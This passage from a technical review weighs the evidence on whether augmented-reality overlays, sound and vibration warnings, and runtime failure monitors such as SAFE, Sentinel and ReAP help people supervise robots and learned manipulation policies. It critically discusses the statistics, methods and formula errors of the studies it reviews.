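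The finding about the robot's location is probably right, but the evidence is not firm. The difference between 13 and seven has a *p*-value of 0.02, which would rise to 0.06 with a simple correction for testing three questions. AR's advantage for perceiving the robot was significant in the statistical model of all the answers (*p* = 0.028), but not quite significant in the model of the robot questions alone (*p* = 0.065).

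Eye tracking suggests why AR users didn't notice more of the room. The table shows the share of fixation time (time the eyes rest on one spot).

| Where participants looked | AR glasses | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Map, in the glasses or on the phone | 35.0% | 64.7% |
| Graphics placed in the room | 28.3% | – |
| Physical surroundings | 29.8% | 29.4% |

AR users spent about 30 percentage points less of this time on the map than phone users did. They spent almost all of that share on the graphics instead, and no more on the physical room than phone users did. The researchers had tried to keep the graphics from drawing too much attention by adjusting their brightness and keeping the path markings stationary on the floor, but the graphics still drew more than intended.

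AR users nevertheless felt they were paying more attention to the room. They agreed less strongly that the interface distracted them from it (3.6 against 4.3 on a five-point scale) and were somewhat more confident that they would notice unexpected changes (3.0 against 2.5). Both differences were borderline. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for supervision because an operator who feels aware of the surroundings has less reason to check them.

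Qu and colleagues also tried to explain why AR users located the robot better. The AR users' eyes made faster jumps between points, and people with faster jumps were more likely to answer correctly. By the researchers' own estimates, these eye movements account for about a third of the advantage (0.138 of a total effect of 0.428), although they conclude that eye movements explain all of it. The remaining two-thirds was not statistically significant, but a sample of 28 people was too small to make significance likely. A simpler explanation is that the robot was easier to find because a bright red sphere hung over it.

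### What the phone comparison can and cannot establish

In Tanke's experiments, people with the overlay knew things that the others had to work out, so their faster reactions might have come from the extra information or from seeing it in place. In the Duke experiment, both groups could find out where the robot was and where it was heading, so the difference between them probably comes from how the interfaces presented this information. The match wasn't perfect, since AR users had a map as well as the graphics in the room, while phone users had to read a phone through a headset. Neither interface marked the toy car or the person walking past, so the questions about them tested what participants noticed without the interface's help.

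A researcher steered the robot along a fixed route, so the events were nearly identical for every participant, but the robot never hesitated or failed on its own. Participants had to predict a rehearsed walk, which may differ from predicting a learned policy that can respond to the same scene in different ways.

The experiment also offered few opportunities to detect a difference. The researchers consider the second question about the robot's position rather easy, and at the third freeze participants could hear the robot beside them. With 15 people in each group, the difference would not have been significant even if 13 people in one group and 10 in the other had noticed a hazard. AR may therefore moderately help or harm awareness of the surroundings in ways this experiment did not detect. The glasses also narrowed everyone's view of the room.

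Nine of the AR users had tried such glasses once or twice, and the other six never had. The researchers expect that with practice people will follow the graphics in their peripheral vision and have more attention left for the room. This is plausible, but testing it would require following the same users over weeks.

### Less effort at the same speed

Overlays can also make a task feel easier without making it faster. In *Assisting MoCap-Based Teleoperation of Robot Arm using Augmented Reality Visualisations*, Zhou, Chacon and colleagues (2025) had people control a robot arm by moving their own right arm, which cameras tracked. This is confusing at first because the robot's arm stands upright on a table, so its joints turn in different directions from a person's. The researchers tested whether a virtual arm in a headset would help people understand how their movements controlled the robot.

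In the first study, 24 people steered the robot's hand to a ring of targets with three kinds of virtual arm and with none. Their completion times and reported workload did not differ significantly across the four conditions. On average, they preferred a human-looking arm in the same orientation as the robot, and they ranked a virtual copy of the robot in the orientation of their own arm below no virtual arm.

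In the second study, another 24 people moved the robot into four postures, with or without the preferred virtual arm drawn over it. Movement time again didn't change significantly. Participants reported less physical demand, effort and frustration with the virtual arm, but the *p*-values were all around 0.03, and none of the three differences would stay significant after a strict correction for the questionnaire's six scales.

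In the interviews, 21 of the 24 participants said the virtual arm helped them learn the controls, but six of these found it redundant or distracting afterwards. A graphic that explains the controls may therefore be worth showing for the first few minutes and then hiding. Catching faults is different, because operators can't learn in advance where every fault will occur.

### Showing what the robot has perceived

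People easily misjudge what a robot can see. The humanoid robot Pepper has a camera that covers about 54° from side to side, while a person sees more than 180°. Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2025), in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, tested four ways of showing this limit to 41 people who were building a model aeroplane with Pepper. One made the robot's eye sockets look deeper, and another put virtual blocks beside its eyes. A third extended the blocks from the head to the table, and the last placed blocks on the table at the edges of the camera's view.

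All four designs helped participants judge which objects the robot could see. Participants answered most accurately with the blocks on the table, but they took longer. They worked fastest with the blocks that extended from the robot's head to the table, perhaps because they could see at once how the edges on the table related to the robot's eyes. Participants' confidence was generally high and didn't differ significantly between the designs. Wang and colleagues warn that people who guess wrongly with the extended blocks may be overconfident. As in the Duke experiment, participants' confidence did not reliably indicate how much they had understood.

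A camera's field of view shows only what the robot could detect. To show what the robot has detected, an interface can mark each recognised object and remove the mark when the robot loses track of it. In *My Caregiver the Cobot*, Pascher, Kronhardt and colleagues (2022) compared three kinds of mark in an online simulation. A robot arm moved over a breakfast table with five objects while a simulated projector on the arm marked the ones the robot had detected. After a few seconds, one mark disappeared. Participants had to click as soon as they noticed and then identify the object.

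The projector covered only a small area around the gripper, so the marks had to point to objects outside it. The simplest design drew a line from the centre of the projection towards each object. The other two also showed distance, one with arcs of large circles around the objects and the other with triangles whose tips pointed to them. In the first experiment, 11 people with severe motor impairments identified the lost object 94% of the time with lines, 78% with triangles and 73% with circles. They reacted in 1.1, 2.5 and 4.3 seconds respectively. The differences between lines and circles were significant, but those between lines and triangles were not.

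A second experiment compared lines with triangles in 116 people without impairments. People correctly identified which object had disappeared 73% of the time with lines and 64% with triangles, and their workload was slightly lower with lines. Reaction times didn't differ significantly. The triangles' extra information about distance apparently didn't make up for the clutter they added, at least when people only needed to know which object had disappeared.

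Both experiments compared marks with other marks and included no condition without a display, so neither measured how much any of the marks helped. In the larger experiment, participants correctly noticed a loss in only about 65% of trials with lines, although they had nothing to do but watch. In 1,111 of the 2,784 trials with either design, they clicked before anything had disappeared. Some of them may not have been trying very hard, as Pascher and colleagues suspect, and the first group did much better, at 90%. But noticing that a mark has gone is also harder than noticing that one has appeared, and real operators usually have other things to look at.

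Such displays would need some adapting for a learned policy, because a policy that turns camera images directly into motion may not keep a list of objects for the interface to draw. The designer could display the results of a separate object detector, but a mark on the carrot would then show only that the detector had found it, and the policy might still reach for the wrong place.

### Clutter, and displays that choose what to show

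Besides attracting attention, graphics can cover things that people need to see. *ARTOO-DARTU* (Fronk, Ye and colleagues, 2026), another study from Duke University, examined this with a small wheeled robot and a headset. A virtual sphere 65 cm wide surrounded the robot. It contained a thought bubble with messages about the robot's state, and a small screen showing the progress of the current command. When these graphics overlapped a printed label or a recognised object, software made them transparent until the view was clear.

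The researchers tested the system with 34 people in a game based on collecting goods in a warehouse. Participants had to find targets using the graphics as well as the labels and objects on real boxes. Those with automatic hiding were 39% faster overall and 61% faster on the parts that required seeing the real boxes. Information about the robot also made people up to 46% faster when the hiding was active, but the same information brought no detectable gain in speed without it. The paper reports the 46% gain for the whole task in one place and for the parts involving real boxes in another.

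The benefit would probably be smaller in a real warehouse. The game used an area of 2.4 by 2.4 metres with 16 boxes, where a large sphere often gets in the way. In the researchers' own simulation of a full-sized warehouse with ten robots, graphics blocked the label the worker currently needed in only 0.4% of frames, counting just labels within the worker's field of view.

Automatic hiding depends on what the software recognises. Fronk and colleagues filled some of the boxes with objects that their detector could identify, but an object it couldn't identify could remain covered. Hiding also removes the robot's status when the robot is in front of something important. It doesn't prevent the kind of distraction that Qu and colleagues found, because a graphic can attract the eyes without covering anything.

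Another approach is to let the operator choose how much to see. In *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction*, Tornberg, Torck and colleagues (2026) had people steer a mobile robot through several rooms, where it picked up and placed objects with its arm. Participants used each of four displays for ten minutes. Augmented reality added graphics to their view of the real surroundings, while virtual reality replaced that view completely with the robot's camera images and other data. A third display, between these two, showed simplified outlines of real surfaces. The fourth let the operator change the amount of virtual content at any time.

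Of the three fixed settings, AR required the least mental effort and caused the least frustration. With the adjustable display, participants completed the most work and reported the lowest workload, but the advantages that Tornberg and colleagues report are over the more virtual settings. Participants grasped more objects with the adjustable display than in virtual reality, and reported less mental demand, effort and frustration than in either virtual reality or the intermediate setting. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from being able to return to something close to AR, so the results are not a clear argument for letting people choose.

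Choosing also requires the operator to know when the graphics are in the way, and the AR users in the Duke experiment may not have known. Qu and colleagues suggest that designers use fewer graphics. Instead of a continuous line on the floor, a sign could appear only where the person has to turn, leaving them free to look around between turns. They have not yet tested whether people would then look at the room.

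## Do visual warnings reduce errors?

Visual warnings can reduce errors, mainly when they show people something they could not otherwise have known. In an experiment where people and a robot arm moved blocks across the same table, people made far fewer mistakes when a headset coloured the arm's next target. The evidence is weaker for programming, because the test of a collision warning there produced no count of collisions. It is weakest for noticing that a robot is failing, which is most of what the supervisor of a learned policy does.

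### What has to happen after a warning appears

Suppose a red marker appears over the pot because the gripper is about to hit the rim. The marker prevents the collision only if the operator notices it, understands that it refers to the rim, believes it, and stops the arm in time. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the probabilities of these steps, each given that the earlier ones succeeded, the warning works with probability *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄. Even if each step succeeds 90% of the time, the warning fails about a third of the time, because 0.9⁴ is about 0.66.

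The last step, stopping the arm in time, depends partly on how early the marker appears. If the gripper moves at 25 cm a second and is 30 cm from the rim when the marker appears, the operator has 1.2 seconds. Someone who needs a second to look up and decide, and another 0.3 seconds to press the button, will be too late, even without counting the time the arm takes to brake. A marker that appears at 60 cm leaves 2.4 seconds, but the software then has to predict further ahead and will raise more false alarms.

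Drivers also benefit from extra time. In *Driving-Simulator-Based Test on the Effectiveness of Auditory Red-Light Running Vehicle Warning System*, participants crashed in 66 of 250 simulated encounters. Age, gender, occupation and driving experience made no significant difference, but a warning sound did. Crashes were less likely when the warning came five seconds ahead rather than three. *Impactful Robots* (2022) tested lights and sounds as signals for runners to brace for a simulated impact. It explains that muscles need time to build up force, but that a warning too far in advance would disturb the player's performance.

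People have more time to correct some errors than others. Someone who writes a program in which two robots collide can correct it before anything moves. Someone who reaches towards a moving arm may have a second or two. An operator who hasn't realised that the gripper is empty may have plenty of time or almost none, depending on what the arm does next. Because the robot made the mistake, nothing in the operator's own actions gives them a reason to look for it.

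### A red sphere for colliding programs

*Augmented Reality-Assisted Multi-Robot Programming with Collision Warning* (Mazur and Yigitbas, 2024) tested a warning about programming errors. Nine computer science students used a headset to program two small Lego robots to each pick up an object and take it to a drop-off area. The researchers arranged the room so that careless programs would make the robots collide. The headset drew saved paths in green and the current one in orange. In one of two tasks, it also showed a red sphere wherever the software predicted a collision, and the student could change the paths until the sphere disappeared. Five students did the task with the warning first, and the other four did it second.

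| Average result | With warning | Without warning |
|---|---|---|
| Usability (0–100, higher is better) | 81.8 | 84.4 |
| Workload (0–100, lower is better) | 28.7 | 24.8 |
| Agreement that the warning helped, or could have helped (1–5) | 4.0 | 3.3 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Usability and workload were slightly worse with the warning, and only the answers to the question about the warning itself favoured it.

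Mazur and Yigitbas nevertheless conclude that the warning helped users avoid collisions. Their experiment cannot support this because they did not count collisions. They had planned to, but their system didn't track moving robots accurately. When two robots crashed, the researchers could not tell whether the program was wrong or a robot was not where the software assumed, so they dropped the measure. Poor tracking also kept most participants from picking up the objects at all.

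Most students rated the warning 4 or 5 after using it, so they probably found it helpful. But comparing the scores of 4.0 and 3.3 doesn't measure the warning's effect, because students answered a different question after each task. After the task with the warning, they rated whether it had helped them avoid collisions. After the other task, they rated whether such a feature could have helped. Some students also gave low ratings because they had written collision-free paths, so they never saw a sphere and hadn't needed the warning.

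Mazur and Yigitbas explain the lower usability score partly by the order of the tasks, since one more student began with the warning version, when everything was unfamiliar. This imbalance is too small to explain much. If usability is *p* points lower the first time someone uses either version, the expected difference between the versions is

(5/9 − 4/9) × *p* = *p*/9.

*p* would have to be about 23 to produce the observed difference of 2.6 points. The first attempt would have to add 35 points to workload to produce the difference of 3.9 points. With nine people, chance is a simpler explanation. The warning may also have added a little work, because a student who sees a sphere has to go back and change the path.

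The researchers could have measured programming errors without tracking the robots. The software already calculated collisions from the programmed paths, so it could have run in the background during the task without the warning and counted the predicted collisions left in each finished program. The count would have been as accurate as the software's collision predictions.

### How the software predicts a collision

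The software treats each path as a series of straight segments and checks whether any segment of one robot's path crosses a segment of the other's. Suppose robot A drives from (0, 0) to (4, 0) and robot B from (2, −3) to (2, 1), with distances in metres. When A has covered a fraction *t* of its segment, it is at (4*t*, 0). When B has covered a fraction *u* of its segment, it is at (2, −3 + 4*u*). These positions are the same when *t* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.75. Both values lie between 0 and 1, so the segments cross at (2, 0).

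The paper prints a general formula for *u*, in which the first segment runs from (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*₂, *y*₂) and the second from (*x*₃, *y*₃) to (*x*₄, *y*₄):

*u* = [(*x*₁ − *x*₂)(*y*₁ − *y*₃) − (*y*₁ − *y*₂)(*x*₁ − *x*₃)] / [(*x*₁ − *x*₂)(*y*₃ − *y*₄) − (*y*₁ − *y*₂)(*x*₃ − *x*₄)].

For robots A and B, this gives −12/16, or −0.75, which has the wrong sign because the formula is missing a minus sign in front. Software that followed the printed version would miss this crossing. It could also report crossings that don't exist. If B drove from (2, 1) to (2, 5), away from A's path, the printed formula would give *u* = 0.25 and the software would report a crossing. Participants saw spheres and found them useful, so the mistake is probably only in the paper.

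Robots whose paths cross collide only if they are at the crossing at the same time. At half a metre a second, A reaches the crossing after 4 seconds and B after 6. The sphere appears only if both robots arrive at "roughly the same time", which the paper doesn't define. With these two programs, the student would see no warning if the tolerance were one second, but would see a red sphere if it were three.

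The right tolerance depends on the size of the robots. A and B are closest after 5 seconds, when A is half a metre past the crossing, B is half a metre short of it, and their centres are 0.71 m apart. In general, if two robots cross at right angles at speed *v* and reach the crossing Δ seconds apart, their centres come within *v*Δ/√2 of each other. Round robots 30 cm across would pass with 41 cm to spare and would touch only if they arrived less than 0.85 seconds apart, so a three-second tolerance would cause a false alarm.

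But 0.85 seconds would be enough only if both robots kept exactly to schedule. If A took two seconds longer than planned to close its claw, it would reach the crossing at the same time as B, and the student would have seen no warning. The tolerance has to cover timing errors as well as the width of the robots, and a wider tolerance produces more false alarms.

Comparing arrival times can also miss a robot that has stopped. Suppose A reaches the crossing after 4 seconds, its program ends there, and B runs into it nearly two seconds later. With a one-second tolerance, the rule as described in the paper gives no warning. To warn of this collision, the software would have to compare the periods during which each robot occupies the spot.

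A separate check looks for paths that come close without crossing. Its printed formula measures the distance from a point to the infinite line through a segment, although the text describes the distance to the segment itself. A point at (2, 4) is three metres beyond the end of B's path, but the formula gives a distance of zero. The timing condition may remove some of these mistakes, depending on how the software applies it. Neither check covers fixed obstacles, which the students' robots also hit.

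### Counting mistakes around a moving arm

Chan, Crouch and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence about mistakes that people make close to a robot in *Design and Implementation of a Human-Robot Joint Action Framework*, because they counted the mistakes. Thirty-seven students each worked with a robot arm to move 15 blocks into two zones on the other side of a table. A number on each block indicated which zone the student should use, but the arm chose its blocks and zones at random.

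The researchers tested two aids. One was a traffic-light display in a headset, which coloured the arm's next block and zone yellow for three seconds, then red when the arm was about to move. Students could take yellow blocks but not red ones, and had to stay out of red zones. The other aid was gaze prediction. If a student looked at a block for 0.8 seconds, the software treated it as the one they wanted, and the arm picked another unless it was already committed to the first. Every student worked with both aids, with each one alone and with neither.

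A placing error occurred when a student put a block into the zone where the arm was placing its own. The table shows the average number of these errors per student in each condition.

| | With gaze prediction | Without gaze prediction |
|---|---|---|
| With traffic light | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Without traffic light | 0.65 | 1.27 |

Students made significantly fewer placing errors with both aids than with no aid or with gaze prediction alone. The comparison with gaze prediction alone is more useful because only the traffic light differs. Chan and colleagues don't report a direct test of the traffic light alone against no aid, but errors fell from 1.27 to 0.37, which also suggests that the light helps.

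Students also took fewer blocks that the arm had already committed to, averaging 0.05 with both aids and 0.49 with neither, but the differences among the four conditions weren't significant. Workload didn't differ significantly either. The task took about three minutes in every condition, so the students avoided mistakes without slowing down.

All four steps were easy in this experiment. The colour appeared on the block and the zone, the students had learned what red and yellow meant, and they had three seconds' warning. They also had good reason to look, because the arm's random choices were hard to predict otherwise. A lamp beside each zone might have prevented some of the same mistakes, so the experiment is stronger evidence for showing the arm's plan in advance than for showing it in a headset.

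Gaze prediction also seems to have halved the placing errors. This is odd because the predictions were right only about half the time, and they affected which block the arm picked up, not where the arm put it.

Two other experiments counted collisions, with opposite results. In *A Virtual Sandbox Approach to Studying the Effect of Augmented Communication*, people in virtual reality collided less often with a robot arm when it signalled hazards through several channels. The researchers expect a smaller difference with a real robot, partly because participants could not feel the simulated arm and may have missed light contacts. Since the channels were used together, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the visual ones.

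Tornberg and colleagues had ten participants steer a mobile robot with different displays. Collisions occurred only with plain AR, at an average of 0.5 per person. The overall test was significant, but none of the comparisons between pairs of displays was. Five collisions are too few to conclude that AR caused them, and this kind of test is unreliable when every other display has a count of zero. Still, the AR graphics didn't prevent every collision.

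### Feeling safe and staying out of the way

People's feelings are a poor guide to whether a warning protects them. In *Investigating the effects of an augmented reality-based warning system* (Omidi, De Winter and colleagues, 2025), 26 people worked with a robot both with and without AR warnings. The warnings improved an objective measure of safety, and participants reported more trust in the AR system, but they did not feel that their surroundings were safer. Their heart-rate variability and skin conductance, used as signs of stress, showed no matching benefit.

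Omidi and colleagues would have missed the improvement if they had relied on questionnaires about how safe people felt. The rise in trust is harder to interpret. It is welcome if the warnings are reliable, but people who trust them may also check the robot less often. An experiment in which the warnings work would not show the harm this could cause.

The choice of display device can change how safe people feel even when the protection stays the same. In *AR-based interaction for safe human-robot collaborative manufacturing*, Hietanen, Latokartano and colleagues (2019) had 20 students assemble parts of a diesel engine with a robot arm. A projector or a headset showed a danger zone around the arm, which stopped automatically if anything entered the zone. Students rated on a five-point scale whether they agreed that the job had a low risk of accident. The score was 4.7 with the projector, 3.7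 with the headset, and 4.6 with neither display, when students had to stay four metres from the moving arm. They complained that the headset had a narrow field of view and made the graphics look closer than they were.

NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* reports that a phone overlay showing a robot's goals, routes and safety zones made people better at anticipating the robot and identifying hazards. This is a more favourable result for understanding than the Duke experiment with AR glasses produced, but people can understand a warning, feel safe and still fail to act on it.

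In *Human Non-Compliance with Robot Spatial Ownership Communicated via Augmented Reality*, Chang, Luebbers and colleagues tested whether visual warnings reduce errors. Twenty students collected toy bricks from bins around a room while a drone flew between the bins. A headset coloured the floor in squares 1.5 metres wide. Blue squares belonged to the person, red ones to the drone and yellow ones to nobody, and participants were told to walk only on blue. At one point the path back disappeared, leaving the participant stuck at a bin for 60 seconds.

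Five of the 20 participants walked back through the red and yellow squares even though they had noticed the colours and knew the rule. One thought the system had a glitch, another was sure they were faster than the drone, and a third explained, "I can see that it's safe". All 20 agreed that they had felt safe throughout, with an average rating of 4.7 out of 5.

With only 20 people, the true rate of disobedience could be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. The five who disobeyed weren't necessarily reckless. Three of them were in the version of the experiment where people and the drone took turns, so the drone was hovering at the far end of the room and the floor was visibly empty. The display showed neither a reason to wait nor how long the wait would be. Four participants asked for a timer, which might have kept some of the five in place. Chang and colleagues also recommend training people in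 what to do when the system behaves unexpectedly, and warning them when they leave the permitted path.

### Warning people or stopping the robot

An automatic stop works even if the operator doesn't trust a coloured warning, but it also makes the benefit of the warning hard to measure. *Virtual Barriers in Augmented Reality for Safe and Effective Human-Robot Cooperation* (Hoang, Chan and colleagues, 2021) had this problem. Thirteen people programmed a robot arm to smooth a sheet of material and then worked in the same space while it moved. They did both tasks once with a headset and once with a flat screen.

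In the headset condition, software surrounded the participant with a virtual cylinder that moved with them. When the cylinder blocked the arm's path, the arm stopped and the software planned a new path around it. Participants could also protect objects by drawing virtual boxes around them. In the flat-screen condition, participants could place similar boxes, but the software didn't protect the participants themselves.

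The experimenter never had to stop the arm in the headset condition, but had to stop it once or twice per participant on average with the flat screen. Replanning around the cylinder probably explains much of the difference, and it would work just as well if the cylinder were invisible. The researchers had drawn the cylinder faintly to avoid distracting people, so it was barely visible. Some participants still worried that the arm would hit them, and about half rated the headset slightly worse on collision risk, although the average rating favoured it.

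The graphics may have helped people place the boxes. On the flat screen, some people put them in the wrong place, and the arm then hit the objects the boxes were meant to protect. Seeing the box beside the real object could well prevent this programming error. But the count of stops does not separate such errors from cases where people stood in the arm's way. The experimenter who decided when to stop the arm also knew which interface the participant was using.

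A fairer test would keep the automatic replanning in both conditions and show the cylinder in only one. *CoHaptics* (2021) did something similar with a forearm device that vibrated to indicate how close the person was to the robot's tool. It compared an imminent collision with and without vibration while the robot's automatic avoidance was available. With vibration, the smallest distance between robot and person grew by 4.1 cm, and the robot's path during avoidance became 81% shorter. A warning can therefore help even when the robot protects people by itself, partly because the robot has less need to detour when the person moves away.

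A robot can also change its path when a warning fails. *Improved Mutual Understanding for Human-Robot Collaboration* describes a device on the hand that vibrates more strongly as the hand approaches any point the robot's body will occupy on the rest of its path. If the person does not move, the robot can plan another path, so missing or ignoring the warning causes a delay instead of a collision. A different vibration tells the person that the path has changed.

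Automatic prevention is limited by its sensors and its speed. The software of Hoang and colleagues replanned 0.75 times a second, so a person walking at one metre a second would cover 1.3 metres between plans. A system that keeps the arm away from people also doesn't check whether the arm is doing its task, so it would let an empty gripper travel to the pot if nobody was in the way.

An automatic stop can also make work faster by allowing people closer to the robot. With Hietanen and colleagues' danger zone, the engine task took 21–24% less time than when students had to stay four metres away, mostly because the robot spent less time waiting. The researchers didn't test the automatic stop without the graphics, so the gain can't be credited to the graphics alone.

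### Sound and vibration

Sound and vibration can alert an operator who is looking elsewhere, and they leave the view clear. But noise can drown out a beep, and a vibration by itself doesn't show where the problem is.

In *Intuitive Spatial Tactile Feedback for Better Awareness about Robot Trajectory*, people were significantly faster when hand vibrations warning of a possible collision also indicated its direction, and they preferred this version. Without the direction, they sometimes had to move both hands around to feel where the vibration grew stronger.

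More elaborate signals don't always work better than plain ones. Gray, Ho and Spence (2014), in *A Comparison of Different Informative Vibrotactile Forward Collision Warnings*, put a vibrating device on the waists of people in a driving simulator. When the vibration strengthened at a rate that depended on how fast they were closing in on the car ahead, they braked sooner than with no warning, but not significantly sooner than with a vibration of constant strength.

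Some of the evidence on vibration and robots is extremely thin. *Enhancing Human-Robot Collaboration Transportation through Obstacle-Aware Vibrotactile Feedback* (Sirintuna, Ozdamar and colleagues, 2023) describes a belt for someone carrying a large object together with a robot. Four vibrating devices on the belt indicate the position and distance of obstacles the person cannot see. The wearers steered around hidden obstacles, but only two people tested the belt.

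A comparison of visual, auditory and tactile warnings has to time the person's response as well as the signal. *Vibrotactile Alerting to Prevent Accidents in Highway Construction Work Zones* describes a useful method for doing this in a virtual road work zone with a light, a buzzer and a vibrating device. The researchers measured the time from the start of the signal until the person began moving to safety, which includes the time needed to notice the warning and decide what it means. To find out whether the warning would prevent an accident, they would also need to know whether the person got clear in time.

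The best signal for work with a robot arm seems to depend on the task. In *Analysing Stress and Perceived Safety in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, Biton, Cohen and Shoval (2026) had 80 students do two tasks with no signal, spoken messages, signals on a screen, or both kinds of signal. In the first task, a student and the arm took turns adding blocks to a tower. Students were fastest with no signal, perhaps because they could already see when the arm had finished and a message gave them something else to wait for.

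In the other task, the students and the arm guided a ball along a path with strings, each controlling one direction. The students did better with more feedback. They were fastest when a projector displayed instructions and the robot's intentions in the workspace, and they also rated the projector highest. But the projector showed more information than the arrows on a screen did, so its advantage may have come from the extra information as well as from its position.

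### When the robot makes the mistake

Biton and colleagues also staged robot failures in some trials. The arm stopped unexpectedly, gave late, incomplete or contradictory status information, or made a safe but wrong movement, such as putting a block in the wrong position or pulling the ball the wrong way. Students trusted the arm less after these failures. Wrong movements reduced their sense of safety most, while unexpected stops mainly made the arm seem less reliable. According to the researchers, clear feedback through several channels helped trust recover.

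The researchers collected ratings, completion times and heart-rate data, but did not report how many students noticed each failure or how quickly they responded, so a recovery in trust does not show that students caught the mistake. Some failures would have been hard to miss, since an arm that stops halfway leaves the student waiting. A block in the wrong position is a better test of whether students notice mistakes, because the arm can move smoothly, finish its turn and leave an error that the student builds on.

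Tanke's orange-packing experiment measured how quickly participants responded to a stopped robot, but they knew what to expect. An operator who watches a learned policy put carrots into a pot for an hour doesn't know whether the next problem will be a missed grasp, a tipped pot or a hand on the table. To test whether a warning helps that operator, an experimenter would have to stage several kinds of failure without announcing them, include some runs without failures, and count both the failures the operator catches and the times they stop the arm when nothing is wrong.

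## How reliable are warnings about a learned policy, and how do people respond to them?

Some warnings about learned policies are fairly reliable, but their accuracy varies a lot with the policy. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tested a new runtime monitor on simulated household tasks. With one policy, the monitor caught 51 of 60 failures and flagged 3 of 90 successful runs. With another policy on the same tasks, it caught 62 of 75 failures but also flagged 21 of 75 successful runs.

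False alarms are a bigger problem in everyday use than in such tests, because a policy good enough to deploy usually succeeds. Experiments with other kinds of alarm show that people often ignore alarms that are usually false and overlook failures when a system they trust gives no warning. Supervisors of learned policies may well do the same, but the main experiments on these monitors measured the alarms, not how people responded to them.

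### Why the warning has to be an estimate

The collision warning for programmed robots compared two paths that the students had already drawn. With a learned policy, the software can check only the current action chunk, which is a second and a half of motion in the carrot set-up. It can check whether this short path hits the rim of the pot, but the path doesn't show whether the gripper is holding the carrot or whether the policy will recover from a missed grasp.

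A runtime monitor calculates a score from whatever it can measure at that moment and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A higher score should mean that failure is more likely, but the score is not necessarily a probability.

One way to predict failure is to score how unfamiliar the scene looks. Agia tested this with two simulated mobile robots that had to close a box. Changing the box's dimensions reduced the policy's success rate from 91% to 41%. Three monitors that compared the robots' observations with earlier successful runs flagged every run with the changed boxes, including the successful ones. The boxes were unfamiliar, but the policy could still close many of them.

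### Reading the policy's internal features

A vision-language-action model converts images and instructions into long lists of numbers, called features, before it produces any motion. *SAFE* (2025) plotted these features for ten simulated tasks. Features from failing runs tended to gather in the same region, whatever the task. In one run, the features moved into this region after the robot dropped a pot.

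The monitor feeds the features from the model's last layer to a small neural network. In the simpler of two versions, the network scores each moment from 0 to 1, and the monitor adds up the scores over the run. In the other version, the network has a memory and produces a single score that takes earlier moments into account. The calculation takes less than a millisecond in both versions.

The researchers trained the network on runs labelled only as successes or failures. This saves a lot of labelling, but it can teach the network that a failed run was going wrong from the start. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that grasps a carrot correctly and fails only when placing it in a bowl. The paper's own monitor is trained to score the most suspicious moment in each failed run higher than the most suspicious moment in a successful one.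 It is also trained to give higher scores after the sharpest rise in score than before it.

*SAFE* reports the chance that its monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher peak score than a randomly chosen successful run. Guessing would give 50%. On simulated tasks that the monitor had not trained on, the monitor's simpler version averaged 78%, and the best alternative averaged 74%. These figures summarise performance across all thresholds, so an operator can't use them to work out how many false alarms to expect at any one threshold.

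Balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of failures caught and the percentage of successful runs not flagged, is easier to interpret. Park and colleagues tested the simpler version of SAFE on a real arm that handled cubes, and its balanced accuracy was 99% on familiar tasks and 80% on new ones. Their own monitor scored 97% and 91%. On kitchen tasks, however, SAFE scored higher on new tasks (88%) than on familiar ones (78%). Accuracy on familiar tasks is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on new ones, although these figures come from researchers who were comparing SAFE with their own method.

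### Comparing successive plans and asking about progress

Agia describes a monitor called Sentinel, in which one part detects erratic motion and another detects lack of progress. The first part compares successive action chunks where they overlap. In the carrot set-up, each chunk covers 30 steps and a new one arrives after ten, so successive chunks share 20 steps. The chunks should roughly agree on those steps if the policy's plan is consistent.

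Comparing one chunk with the next isn't enough, because the policy may have two good options. It could pass the pot on the left or on the right and choose at random. Sentinel therefore draws many possible chunks each time and measures the statistical distance between the two sets. If both contain a similar mix of left and right, the distance is small. The monitor adds up the distances over the run:

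η = *D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ⱼ,

where *D*ᵢ is the distance between one set of predictions and the next over the steps they share. The total can reveal an arm that jitters slightly throughout the run as well as one that suddenly changes its plan.

An empty gripper moving steadily towards the pot would pass this test, because its chunks agree. Sentinel's other part uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures. The monitor gives it the camera images so far, the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit, and the model has to answer "ok" or "failure". The model has to be given the earlier images as well as the current one. In the box task, a model that saw only one image flagged every successful run as a failure.

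In some of these tests, GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to answer. Agia accepts this delay because stalling and drifting are less urgent than erratic motion, but a robot arm can finish a task incorrectly in that time.

The two parts complement each other. On two simulated tasks where the policy mostly failed to make progress, comparing chunks alone caught 44% of failures, while both parts together caught 93%. On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and falsely flagged one of ten good runs. With so few runs, the true rates could be as low as 69% for detection and as high as 45% for false alarms.

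Comparing chunks works less well with some larger policies. OpenVLA usually predicts only one step at a time, so there is no overlap to compare. Liu and colleagues tried the method with π₀, a vision-language-action model that does predict chunks, but the method's balanced accuracy was only 58%. With a newer version of π₀, the monitor had to draw many chunks for each check, so a check took 224 milliseconds, while the policy itself needed 67.

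### Predicting what the next motion will lead to

ReAP, the monitor from the opening example, also has two parts. One, the detector, estimates from the current camera images whether the run is failing. Liu and colleagues trained it with a label that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed run and stays at 0 throughout a successful one. The label only roughly approximates when a run went wrong, but it avoids treating the beginning of every failed run as a failure.

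The predictor takes a compressed description of the current scene and the policy's proposed actions, and predicts the description after those actions, ten steps later for most policies. The detector then scores this predicted scene. If the gripper is about to close beside the carrot, the predicted scene may look wrong even though the current image looks fine. ReAP raises an alarm if either part passes its threshold.

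To test whether the predictor uses the proposed actions, the researchers replaced them with actions from another run of the same task. The predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%, so the actions evidently help, but it can also detect many failures from the scene.

The two parts often flag different runs, as the results for OpenVLA show. They come from one training run at one threshold setting.

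| Part that raised an alarm | Failed runs (of 75) | Good runs (of 75) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 41 | 6 |
| Predictor only | 17 | 7 |
| Detector only | 4 | 8 |
| Neither | 13 | 54 |

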